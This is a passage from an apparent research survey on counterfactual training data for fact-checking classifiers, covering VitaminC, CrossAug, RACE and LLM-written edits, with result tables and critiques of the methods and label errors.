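The four pairs have the same structure as the Tim Roth pairs, so neither the claim nor the evidence is enough on its own to determine the verdict. The claims also avoid the exact sales figures in the evidence. Schuster and colleagues asked annotators to do this where they could, because a claim usually shares more words with evidence that supports it, and a classifier could use that overlap to guess the verdict. For these pairs, the classifier has to work out that 4.7 million is less than 5 million.

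When a revision only adds a fact, the old sentence neither supports nor refutes a claim about that fact, so the pair is labeled "not enough information". Real revisions produced 325,724 pairs, about half of them labeled "supported". A classifier given only the claims from these pairs scored 50%, the same as always answering "supported".

### In what sense these are human edits

Kaushik and colleagues paid people to edit a text so that its label would change. Wikipedia's editors changed facts for reasons such as updating a sales figure or correcting a mistake, and knew nothing about claims or verdicts. The labels reversed only because annotators later wrote claims to fit the edits.

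This avoids a problem with the film reviews, where BERT could often recognise an edited text by its style. Nobody edited the real Wikipedia sentences for the task, so they contain no such trace. The annotators' habits may still show in the claims, but each claim appears with two different labels, so those habits don't help a model predict the label.

The disadvantage is that the researchers could not control what changed. The Prius revision altered four things: the units sold, their share of the total, the total itself and the date. Editors also tend to update the same kinds of facts. In a sample of 100 claims from real revisions, 48% were about quantities, and about 15% of all claims from real revisions concerned COVID-19. Joshi and He's argument about incomplete edits suggests that a classifier trained only on real revisions could learn to compare numbers and neglect other facts.

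Another 163,180 pairs came from invented revisions, which widened the range of claims. Annotators took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and edited the evidence to reverse the verdict. They also wrote a second claim that had the opposite verdict from the first under each version of the evidence. In a sample of these claims, 58% were about people, places or other entities and only 9% were about quantities. This part of VitaminC is counterfactual editing in the usual sense, except that the annotators edited the evidence.

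### Results with and without VitaminC

Schuster and colleagues trained two sizes of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses fewer parameters by sharing them between layers. The table compares training on FEVER alone with training on FEVER and VitaminC together. The flip rate is the share of FEVER claims for which a classifier changes its verdict when shown contrasting evidence, and the other figures are accuracies, all in per cent:

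| Test | ALBERT-base, FEVER | ALBERT-base, both | ALBERT-xlarge, FEVER | ALBERT-xlarge, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (in-domain) | 95.1 | 94.2 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial claims | 62.0 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 80.9 |
| Symmetric set | 81.2 | 91.6 | 87.1 | 94.8 |
| VitaminC, real revisions | 54.8 | 86.3 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
| VitaminC, invented revisions | 79.2 | 91.1 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| ANLI (inference) | 32.9 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 40.3 |
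| Flip rate | 55.5 | 85.9 | 64.6 | 90.9 |

The adversarial claims are the most useful test because teams in a competition wrote them to defeat classifiers trained on FEVER, without using the VitaminC procedure. Accuracy on them rose by 6.8 points for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger one. Both models lost less than a point on FEVER. Thorne and Vlachos's fine-tuned classifiers had lost at least three points on FEVER, even with protection against forgetting.

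The Symmetric set is a less independent test. Annotators created VitaminC's invented revisions with the same method that Schuster, Shah and colleagues had used for the Symmetric set in 2019, so VitaminC's training data included many thousands of pairs of the kind being tested. The same concern applies to the flip rate, which also measures responses to contrasting evidence for FEVER claims.

Flip rate should be read alongside accuracy, because a classifier that picked one of the three verdicts at random would change its answer two-thirds of the time, slightly more often than ALBERT-xlarge did after training on FEVER alone. The measure is meaningful here because these classifiers judge about 95% of ordinary FEVER pairs correctly, so when one fails to flip, it has usually kept a verdict that the new evidence has made wrong.

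Classifiers trained on FEVER did much worse on the real revisions than on the invented ones. This is probably because half of the claims involve quantities and about a fifth of the test pairs lack enough information in a way that FEVER doesn't prepare a classifier for. In VitaminC, the insufficient evidence is nearly identical to a sentence that supports the claim, whereas for FEVER the researchers filled in the missing evidence with a random sentence from a related article.

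On ANLI, the gains were modest and the final scores remained low. Another test contained 186 FEVER claims rewritten to include words that tend to mislead a classifier. ALBERT-xlarge's score on this test rose from 32.8% to 65.6%, but the same model scored 72.6% when trained only on MNLI, with no fact-checking data. The test is too small and its results too erratic to be strong evidence.

The gains reported in the paper's abstract are larger, at 10% on adversarial fact checking and 6% on adversarial inference. They match the results for ALBERT-xlarge trained on VitaminC alone, which scored 82.5% on the adversarial claims and 42.7% on ANLI. But that model scored only 76.0% on FEVER, so the results from combined training are a better measure of what VitaminC adds to an existing system.

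### More data or contrasting data

VitaminC has about 370,000 training pairs, twice the number of claims in all of FEVER. Schuster and colleagues trained every classifier for the same number of steps, repeating examples from the smaller datasets. The models trained on both VitaminC and FEVER therefore did not train for longer, but they saw far more distinct examples.

A comparison with MNLI helps separate the two explanations. MNLI has 412,702 pairs, about as many as VitaminC, according to *MExAS* (2026), a study of search systems that reuses both datasets. When Schuster and colleagues added MNLI to FEVER, ALBERT-xlarge's accuracy on the adversarial claims fell from 72.6% to 70.0%, while its accuracy on the Symmetric set rose from 87.1% to 89.8%, about a third of the gain from VitaminC. Adding ANLI raised the Symmetric score to 91%, about half the gain from VitaminC, and left the adversarial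 score almost unchanged at 73%. Extra data of other kinds can therefore explain part of the result on the Symmetric set, but not the result on the adversarial claims.

Schuster and colleagues also held the amount of data constant. They built training sets of 100,000 supported and refuted pairs, varied the proportions drawn from FEVER and VitaminC, and trained three times on each mixture. Classifiers did better on both the adversarial claims and the Symmetric set as the share from VitaminC increased. VitaminC therefore passed the substitution test that counterfactual SNLI pairs had failed.

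The greater variety of VitaminC's edits may explain the difference. The SNLI edits repeated much of the wording of a small set of originals, while VitaminC draws on more than 100,000 revisions by Wikipedia editors, plus synthetic ones. FEVER also had more bias to correct, because the wording of its claims often reveals the verdict.

Even the 100,000-pair experiment doesn't show that the contrast itself is responsible, because VitaminC also differs from FEVER in its annotators, its many numerical claims and its instruction to avoid copying words from the evidence. A cleaner experiment would train one model on 50,000 VitaminC claims, each with both versions of the evidence, and another on 100,000 VitaminC claims with one version each. The dataset is large enough, but Schuster and colleagues did not try this.

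They also tested fact checking only with evidence from Wikipedia. Their closest equivalent to the out-of-domain tests used for hate speech was a test of transfer to natural language inference. ALBERT-xlarge scored 79% on MNLI after training on VitaminC alone and 38% after training on FEVER alone. The difference is large, but the two training sets were of unequal size and MNLI doesn't contain claims that need fact checking.

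### Flagging revisions and finding the decisive words

The annotations have two further uses. The first is to flag Wikipedia edits that change a fact, so that volunteers can check them. ALBERT-base scored 83.2 macro F1 on this task when it read the full old and new sentences, compared with 63.6 for a rule based on the number of characters changed.

The second is to find the words in the evidence that decide the verdict. Schuster and colleagues trained a model to change the verdict to "not enough information" by hiding as few words as possible. The revisions can guide this training without extra annotation, because the words an editor replaced are usually the ones that matter. With this guidance, the model's F1 against words marked by people rose from 37.3 to 47.4 on 300 examples. Moderators could use the highlighted words to see why a classifier rejected a claim, but at this accuracy many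 of those words would be wrong.

### Later uses and errors in the labels

Researchers now use VitaminC well beyond the original experiments, including in factual consistency checkers, which test whether a text agrees with its source. It is one of 11 datasets in TRUE, a benchmark for these checkers. In *Ev²R*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) built a tool for scoring retrieved evidence and fine-tuned part of it on VitaminC and three other fact-checking datasets. *R2VC* (2026) describes a full fact-checking system that learns from VitaminC and is tested mainly on data from FEVER.

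The dataset is also used to test search. *MExAS* includes the dataset's refuted pairs in a collection where a system has to find every contradiction, and *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the dataset to test whether a system finds evidence on both sides of a claim. The second study had to leave the contrasting claims out of its accuracy score, because once a system has retrieved both the old and the new sentence, the claim has no single correct verdict unless something shows which sentence is current. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the classifier one sentence at a time, but a working fact checker would often face it.

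An audit suggests that some of VitaminC's labels are wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had several language models relabel 160 examples. Two of the researchers then judged the 17.5% of examples where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They found that 13 of the 160 labels (8.1%) were wrong, and estimated that at least 4.4% of labels in the full dataset are wrong. They did not review the labels that the models agreed with, so the audit could have missed errors that people and models share.

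This error rate is not unusual. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 other fact-checking benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. Correcting these changed the ranking of the models tested, and one small specialised checker fell from second to fifth among nine. Differences of a point or two between classifiers on VitaminC may therefore reflect labelling errors as much as classifier quality.

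### A current small model on changing numbers

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on real VitaminC revisions that change a number. They compared the model without fine-tuning to three fine-tuned versions. One was trained on real-world claims plus copies in which a program had altered the numbers but not the evidence, another on about 16,000 pairs from VitaminC, and the third on both datasets.

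They also used a stricter measure than the flip rate. A model gets credit for one of the 5,227 contrasting pairs only if it judges the claim correctly against both versions of the evidence. All figures are percentages:

| Fine-tuning | Single verdicts correct | Both versions correct | Refuting version wrongly accepted | Accuracy on altered-claim test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 84.3 | 8.4 | not reported |
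| Altered claims | 78.4 | 54.5 | 31.5 | 97.5 |
| VitaminC | 98.1 | 96.6 | 2.5 | 80.9 |
| Both | 98.3 | 97.2 | 1.7 | 98.2 |

Training on altered claims made the model much worse at handling altered evidence. It had learned to check whether two numbers were close, which worked for the altered claims but not for claims that state a limit. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. The VitaminC model instead did poorly on altered claims. Joshi and He had found the same kind of problem when they trained on single types of edit. Training on both altered claims and VitaminC solved it here.

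The benefit of VitaminC over no fine-tuning is smaller than it appears in the table, because Aarnes and Setty counted missing or unusable verdicts as errors. The model without fine-tuning gave no usable verdict in 704 of 11,887 cases. When it did, it was right 96.7% of the time, only 1.4 points below the model trained on VitaminC. It also wrote several hundred words or word fragments of reasoning for each verdict, while the fine-tuned models answered at once. In 2021, training on VitaminC raised ALBERT-xlarge's accuracy on real revisions by 30 points. For a current model that reasons before it answers, much of the remaining gain on numerical revisions is faster answers in a consistent format.

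Scores this high are also hard to reconcile with the audit. If 8% of these labels were wrong, a model would need to repeat many of the annotators' mistakes to score 98%. The numerical pairs probably have fewer wrong labels than the rest, since annotators can more easily agree on whether 4.7 is less than 5. The untrained model may also have seen some of the examples, because VitaminC has been public since 2021.

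Aarnes and Setty tested two larger commercial models, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on altered claims but not on VitaminC. Both correctly judged about 74% of the true claims that the alteration had made false. A large share of their errors were on claims whose number the program had replaced with "#" symbols. The models got at most 20% of these right, but the test counts them as false, which is a questionable label for a claim with a missing number. When the program substituted a random number, the models scored 90% and 92%.

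### Evidence that contradicts what a model has learned

The invented revisions also test whether a model relies on the evidence it is given when that evidence contradicts what it learned in training. Schuster and colleagues tried a few such cases on GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Given a sentence stating that the Walt Disney Company was the only owner of Cartoon Network, GPT-3 failed to reject a claim that Turner Broadcasting System owned it. GPT-3 correctly judged 7 of the 17 published examples, while the classifiers they trained got all 17 right. The sample is small, and they describe the test as exploratory.

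Recent models follow a contradicting document far more readily, at least when the context contains no competing answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence with a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. All five models gave the wrong answer less often when the fact was well known. A fact-checking system should therefore show a model the evidence before asking for a verdict.

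The plausibility of the evidence matters too. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from a passage, even when it contradicted their knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with its knowledge. Some of the implausible passages were absurd, such as one that attributed grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. VitaminC's invented evidence is usually plausible, such as a changed nationality, so Jeripity Venkata's results are probably a better guide to how current models would handle it.

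The same bias can affect evaluation, because researchers often use language models to grade answers. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong because it was false in reality, even though it matched the passage and the answer key. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 between people. A model grading answers about invented evidence could therefore mark a classifier's correct answers wrong.

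On real political and factual claims, models seem much less willing to change their verdicts. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, first had seven models judge claims repeatedly without evidence, then gave them evidence against their verdicts. The table covers verdicts that a model had given every time it was asked:

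| Model | Wrong verdicts corrected after accurate evidence | Correct verdicts kept despite false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 41% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 40% |
| Llama3-8B | 31% | 30% |

The first column shows a failure by any standard, since even the best model kept more than half of its confident mistakes after seeing accurate evidence. The second column may show success or failure, depending on the system's purpose. Sun, Shang and colleagues count a kept verdict as correct because the evidence is false. In VitaminC, the right verdict is whatever the evidence supports, so keeping the old one would be an error. VitaminC's rule suits a system that uses an already vetted source. A system that searches the open web needs some resistance to false evidence, because otherwise anyone who can publish a page can change its verdicts.

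These models were also smaller or older than most of those Jeripity Venkata tested, and the claims were harder. Some of the false evidence was real evidence with names replaced, which may have made it irrelevant to the claim instead of contradicting it. If so, keeping the original verdict would be reasonable.

Facts that change over time may be especially difficult for models. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that new evidence changes models' output least on facts that change or are disputed, the kinds that most real Wikipedia revisions concern. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when comparing facts by how often their database entries had changed, but tested mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. Sun, Shang and colleagues found that models accept evidence about events after their training more readily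 than evidence against a mistake they make confidently. Models may therefore have difficulty with facts they have already learned in several versions, not with new facts in general.

Contradicting evidence is also easier for a model to act on than missing evidence. In Deng and colleagues' deletion test, even language models without fine-tuning often kept their verdicts, and sometimes cited an unrelated sentence instead. VitaminC contains pairs with insufficient evidence, but that evidence is still on the topic of the claim, so a model gets little practice at recognising that the relevant evidence is absent altogether.

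Training a general-purpose model to follow invented evidence may damage its knowledge of real facts. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models had difficulty combining a counterfactual premise with their stored knowledge, and that simple fine-tuning to improve this often damaged that knowledge. This loss matters little for a classifier that only compares a claim with its evidence, but more for a model that also has to find the evidence or answer other questions.

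## Machine-written counterfactual claims for fact checking

Annotators had to write VitaminC's claims, even though Wikipedia's editors had supplied much of the contrasting evidence. Other researchers have tried using programs to write the claims, alter the evidence, or both. The main risk is a wrong label, because usually no one checks the verdict each edit produces before training begins. Wrong labels were common when language models edited abusive text.

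### Crossing a new claim with altered evidence

Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, automated the four-pair design of the Symmetric test set. Their method starts from a FEVER claim that its evidence supports, such as the claim that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed "over 30 days", and takes three steps:

1. BART, a language model that rewrites text, produces a new claim that the evidence refutes. Here it changes "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days".
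2. A program compares the two claims to find the words that changed. It then searches the evidence for the old words and puts the new ones in their place.
3. The program pairs each claim with each version of the evidence, which gives two supported pairs and two refuted ones.

The second step works only when the evidence uses the same words as the claim. The program also skips this step if more than three words changed, because longer replacements often make no sense in the evidence. In that case, it keeps only the new claim with the original evidence, as a refuted pair. The method added 58 new pairs for every 100 original ones.

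People still contributed indirectly, because Lee and colleagues had trained BART on an existing dataset in which annotators wrote a false counterpart for each true claim.

They trained BERT on FEVER with and without the new pairs. Besides FEVER and the Symmetric set, they tested it on the adversarial claims used for VitaminC and on FM2, a set of claims that crowdworkers wrote in a game designed to produce difficult ones. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs:

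| Training | FEVER | Symmetric | Adversarial claims | FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.2 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 40.8 |
| Random word changes added | 85.1 | 58.6 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Paraphrased claims added | 84.3 | 59.0 | 52.5 | 40.6 |
| Reweighting | 85.6 | 61.9 | 49.9 | 43.8 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 65.3 | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| CrossAug | 85.3 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 44.2 |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 85.7 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
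| CrossAug, new evidence only | 85.9 | 67.1 | 51.5 | 43.7 |

CrossAug raised accuracy on the Symmetric set by 10 points and lowered it on FEVER by less than one point. Most of the gain came from the altered evidence, which gives the same claim two verdicts. The amount of extra data can't explain the gain, because the random changes and paraphrases added even more pairs and had almost no effect on Symmetric accuracy.

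The other tests are less favourable to CrossAug. On the adversarial claims, it gained two points, while simple paraphrasing gained three. On FM2, the product of experts did better without any new text. CrossAug's pairs have the same structure as the Symmetric set, so its large gain there shows that it reduces claim-only bias, but not that it makes a classifier much better at checking difficult claims. All the FM2 scores are also below the 50% expected from random guessing between its two labels, probably because BERT often predicted "not enough information", which is never correct there.

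Lee and colleagues also tried CrossAug with only 2,427 FEVER examples, 1% of the training data. BERT trained this way did better on the Symmetric set than BERT with ordinary training on all of FEVER. The method could help where labelled claims are scarce, if a suitable claim generator already exists.

### Why several pieces of evidence are harder to edit

Multi-hop fact verification involves checking claims that need evidence from several pages. One such claim is that the 1994 British romantic comedy in which Charlotte Coleman played Scarlett featured the song "Love". According to one page, Reg Presley wrote a song used in *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. According to a second, Coleman played Scarlett in that film, and a third describes the film as a 1994 British romantic comedy.

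The film's title connects the three pages, although the claim never mentions it. If an editor changed the title on only one page, the pages would no longer be connected, and the correct verdict would be "not enough information" instead of "refuted". CrossAug does not prevent this, because it selects what to edit by comparing two claims and does not check the links between pieces of evidence.

Deleting evidence may similarly leave text that still supports the claim, because FEVER's annotators recorded enough sentences to justify each verdict but not always every relevant one. Deng and colleagues had three language models look for the missing sentences before the deletion. Removing this step lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 83.5% on Check-COVID but raised it from 74.9% to 77.4% on Climate-FEVER.

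### Editing the evidence first

Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*, designed a method called RACE for claims of this kind. It edits the evidence before writing a claim:

1. **Explain.** A model marks the sentences and words in the evidence that determine the verdict.
2. **Edit.** A program replaces dates, places and numbers among those words with others from the dataset, and swaps the names of people or organisations within the example. It repeats each change wherever the same name occurs. In the film example, 1994 becomes 1948 and Reg Presley takes Charlotte Coleman's place. A classifier must then judge that the edited evidence refutes the original claim, or the program discards the edit.
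3. **Generate.** T5, another language model, writes ten claims based on the edited evidence. The program steers it to include at least one of the marked names, dates or numbers from each piece of evidence.
4. **Filter.** The classifier compares the new claims with the original evidence and rejects any that would keep the original verdict. The program keeps the remaining claim that is closest to the original in meaning and in the names it mentions.

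In the new claim for the film, Marmalade Atkins directed a 1948 British romantic comedy in which Reg Presley played Charlotte Coleman. The claim also included a sentence about the song. The original evidence refutes this claim, which is odd because Marmalade Atkins is a fictional character and Charlotte Coleman has become a role. If the original evidence refutes a claim, RACE leaves the evidence unchanged and writes a new claim that the evidence supports.

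In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues paired the new claims with the original evidence, so the same evidence appears with both verdicts, but each claim still has only one. This pairing corrects for shortcuts in the evidence, whereas CrossAug's altered evidence mainly corrects for shortcuts in the claim.

Evidence can contain strong shortcuts too. In *Causal Walk*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024) studied PolitiHop, a set of political claims, and found that one sentence about a flagged post appears 85 times in the training data, usually with the verdict "refuted". They had GPT-4 write contrasting claims and evidence for a symmetric version of PolitiHop's test set. Four classifiers that scored 87% to 89% on an existing version scored 51% to 57% on the new one. Errors in GPT-4's pairs may account for part of the drop.

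### Small gains from RACE

Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 18,171 claims from HoVer, a multi-hop dataset based on Wikipedia, and added between about 5,500 and 18,171 machine-written examples, depending on the method. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The first column of figures, calculated from the published label counts, shows the score for always choosing the most common verdict:

| Test data | Most common verdict | HoVer only | CrossAug | ChatGPT | RACE, T5-base | RACE, T5-large |
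|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer (in-domain) | 50.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| FEVER (also Wikipedia) | 50.0 | 76.7 | 65.9 | 77.8 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| FEVEROUS (also Wikipedia) | 52.9 | 69.4 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| PolitiHop, politics | 82.4 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 44.5 | 52.9 | 47.1 |
| SciFact, science | 66.0 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| HealthVer, health | 57.7 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
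| PubHealth, health | 53.6 | 53.0 | 39.2 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| FM2 (challenge) | 51.0 | 61.5 | 56.1 | 50.7 | 62.2 | 61.2 |
| VitaminC (challenge) | 58.3 | 67.1 | 61.7 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 67.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that RACE makes the classifier more robust on the challenge sets, but the classifier's scores on those sets changed by less than a point in either direction. ChatGPT's claims gave the best result on VitaminC. Adding RACE's edited evidence to the training data, so that some claims appear with both verdicts, also did not produce a clear gain on VitaminC.

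The out-of-domain gains are also weak evidence. RACE with T5-base gained four points on PolitiHop and nearly three on SciFact, but these tests contain only 119 and 188 claims, so each gain amounts to five claims. On PolitiHop, SciFact and HealthVer, every classifier in the table did worse than always choosing the most common verdict. The 3.6-point gain with T5-large on PubHealth is more substantial, at about 42 of 1,172 claims.

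RACE mostly beat the other methods, but the comparison put CrossAug at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues used only its new claims, leaving out the altered evidence that had produced most of its benefit. They also seem to have kept failed rewrites. In the film example, CrossAug returned the claim unchanged, and Lee and colleagues would have discarded such a rewrite. Zhu and colleagues can have discarded very few, because the training set gained 11,003 CrossAug claims from 11,023 supported originals.

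### How often the verdict changed

Zhu and colleagues used a classifier trained on HoVer to estimate how often each method's claims had the intended new verdict:

| Method | Intended verdict, according to the classifier |
|---|---|
| CrossAug | 31% |
| GPT-3 | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 42% |
| Polyjuice | 61% |
| RACE, T5-base, before filtering | 84% |
| RACE, T5-base, after filtering | 95% |

RACE's 95% figure is inflated because a similar classifier had already removed the claims it classified as failures. The 84% figure is fairer for comparison with the other methods, which had no such filter.

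But the classifier may also underrate ChatGPT. ChatGPT changed "British" to "American" in the film claim, and the evidence clearly refutes the new claim. A classifier that misses such small changes would count this as a failure, even though it most needs to train on the examples it gets wrong. A similar classifier mislabels about one in six of HoVer's own test claims. RACE's lead doesn't rest on the classifier alone, since three postgraduate students also rated claims based on 60 originals and preferred RACE's, especially for variety.

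The models and the prompt are also old. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT one worked example and acknowledged that better prompts might help. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) reports that, on other tasks, the quality of a model's counterfactuals depends heavily on how well the model does the task. Current models should therefore write better counterfactuals.

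### Current language models as editors

A current model can edit evidence more flexibly than CrossAug's word search, and at low cost. For question answering, *COFFEQA* (2026) prompts a model to rewrite a passage so that it supports a different answer. The model must replace every mention of the old answer, along with any wording that depends on it grammatically, and leave the rest unchanged. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), GPT-4o produced about 29,000 invented answers with supporting text for $78, or about a quarter of a cent each. A new GPT-4o session checked each answer against its text.

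In fact checking, Sun, Shang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the false evidence for their experiments, but they used it only to test models.

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceJudge*, used machine edits for training. Their task is to check each sentence of an AI-written scientific paragraph against text and figures and label it as supported or as one of four kinds of error. GPT-5.5 first analysed the real errors in the training data and described recurring patterns, such as citing the wrong figure. A language model then introduced the same kinds of error into supported sentences, for example by changing a figure number. A program rejected outputs that altered more than one sentence or failed other checks.

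They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads text and images, on 3,000 paragraphs with and without the edits. The overall score is the average of macro F1 and the share of paragraphs with every sentence labelled correctly:

| Added to the training data | Paragraphs added | Macro F1 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| Specific error patterns | 800 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
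| More general types of change | 500 | 0.793 | 0.819 |
| More general types of change, larger set | 2,500 | 0.788 | 0.818 |
| Changes applied to other sciences | 800 | 0.770 | 0.816 |

Specific patterns helped most, and five times as many general edits brought no further gain. The edits also seem much more reliable than those of 2023, since a manual check found 94 of 100 clearly valid. But the 800 paragraphs with specific patterns roughly doubled the erroneous sentences in training, from 1,568 to 3,208, and Cai and colleagues did not test adding the same number of new real errors instead. They also used the same test paragraphs to choose parts of their system, so the scores may be slightly too high.

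*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) changes something that should not affect the verdict, the "high" or "low" reliability label that models receive with each source. A program swapped these labels in the training data but kept the evidence and verdict the same. In four of six settings, this made a model with 4 billion parameters 7% to 35% less likely to change its verdict when the labels were swapped, without lowering accuracy. It had no detectable effect on a model with 8 billion parameters.

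### Human and machine edits compared indirectly

No study of fact checking seems to have trained the same classifier on equal numbers of human and machine edits. The closest available comparison is between BERT trained with CrossAug's machine-written claims and ALBERT-base trained with VitaminC's human-written claims. Both classifiers gained about 10 points on the Symmetric set and lost less than one on FEVER. On the adversarial claims, VitaminC added about seven points and CrossAug about two. These results suggest that machine edits can correct much of the claim-only bias, while human-written data may help more with other difficulties.

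The comparison can't show that human authorship made the difference. VitaminC added about 370,000 pairs and CrossAug about 140,000, the classifiers were different, and their starting scores on the Symmetric set (59% for BERT and 81% for ALBERT-base) suggest that the tests were set up differently. Schuster and colleagues also showed that VitaminC's pairs help when they replace FEVER pairs in a training set of fixed size. Lee and colleagues only added pairs, although their paraphrase control rules out more data alone as the explanation.

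VitaminC's invented revisions would allow a direct comparison of human-written and machine-written claims, because annotators made them by editing FEVER's evidence. A current language model could edit the same evidence and write the same number of claims. Researchers could then train one classifier on each version and test both on claims from outside Wikipedia. Training a third classifier on the machine-written version, after people had corrected its labels, would show how much of any difference came from wrong labels.
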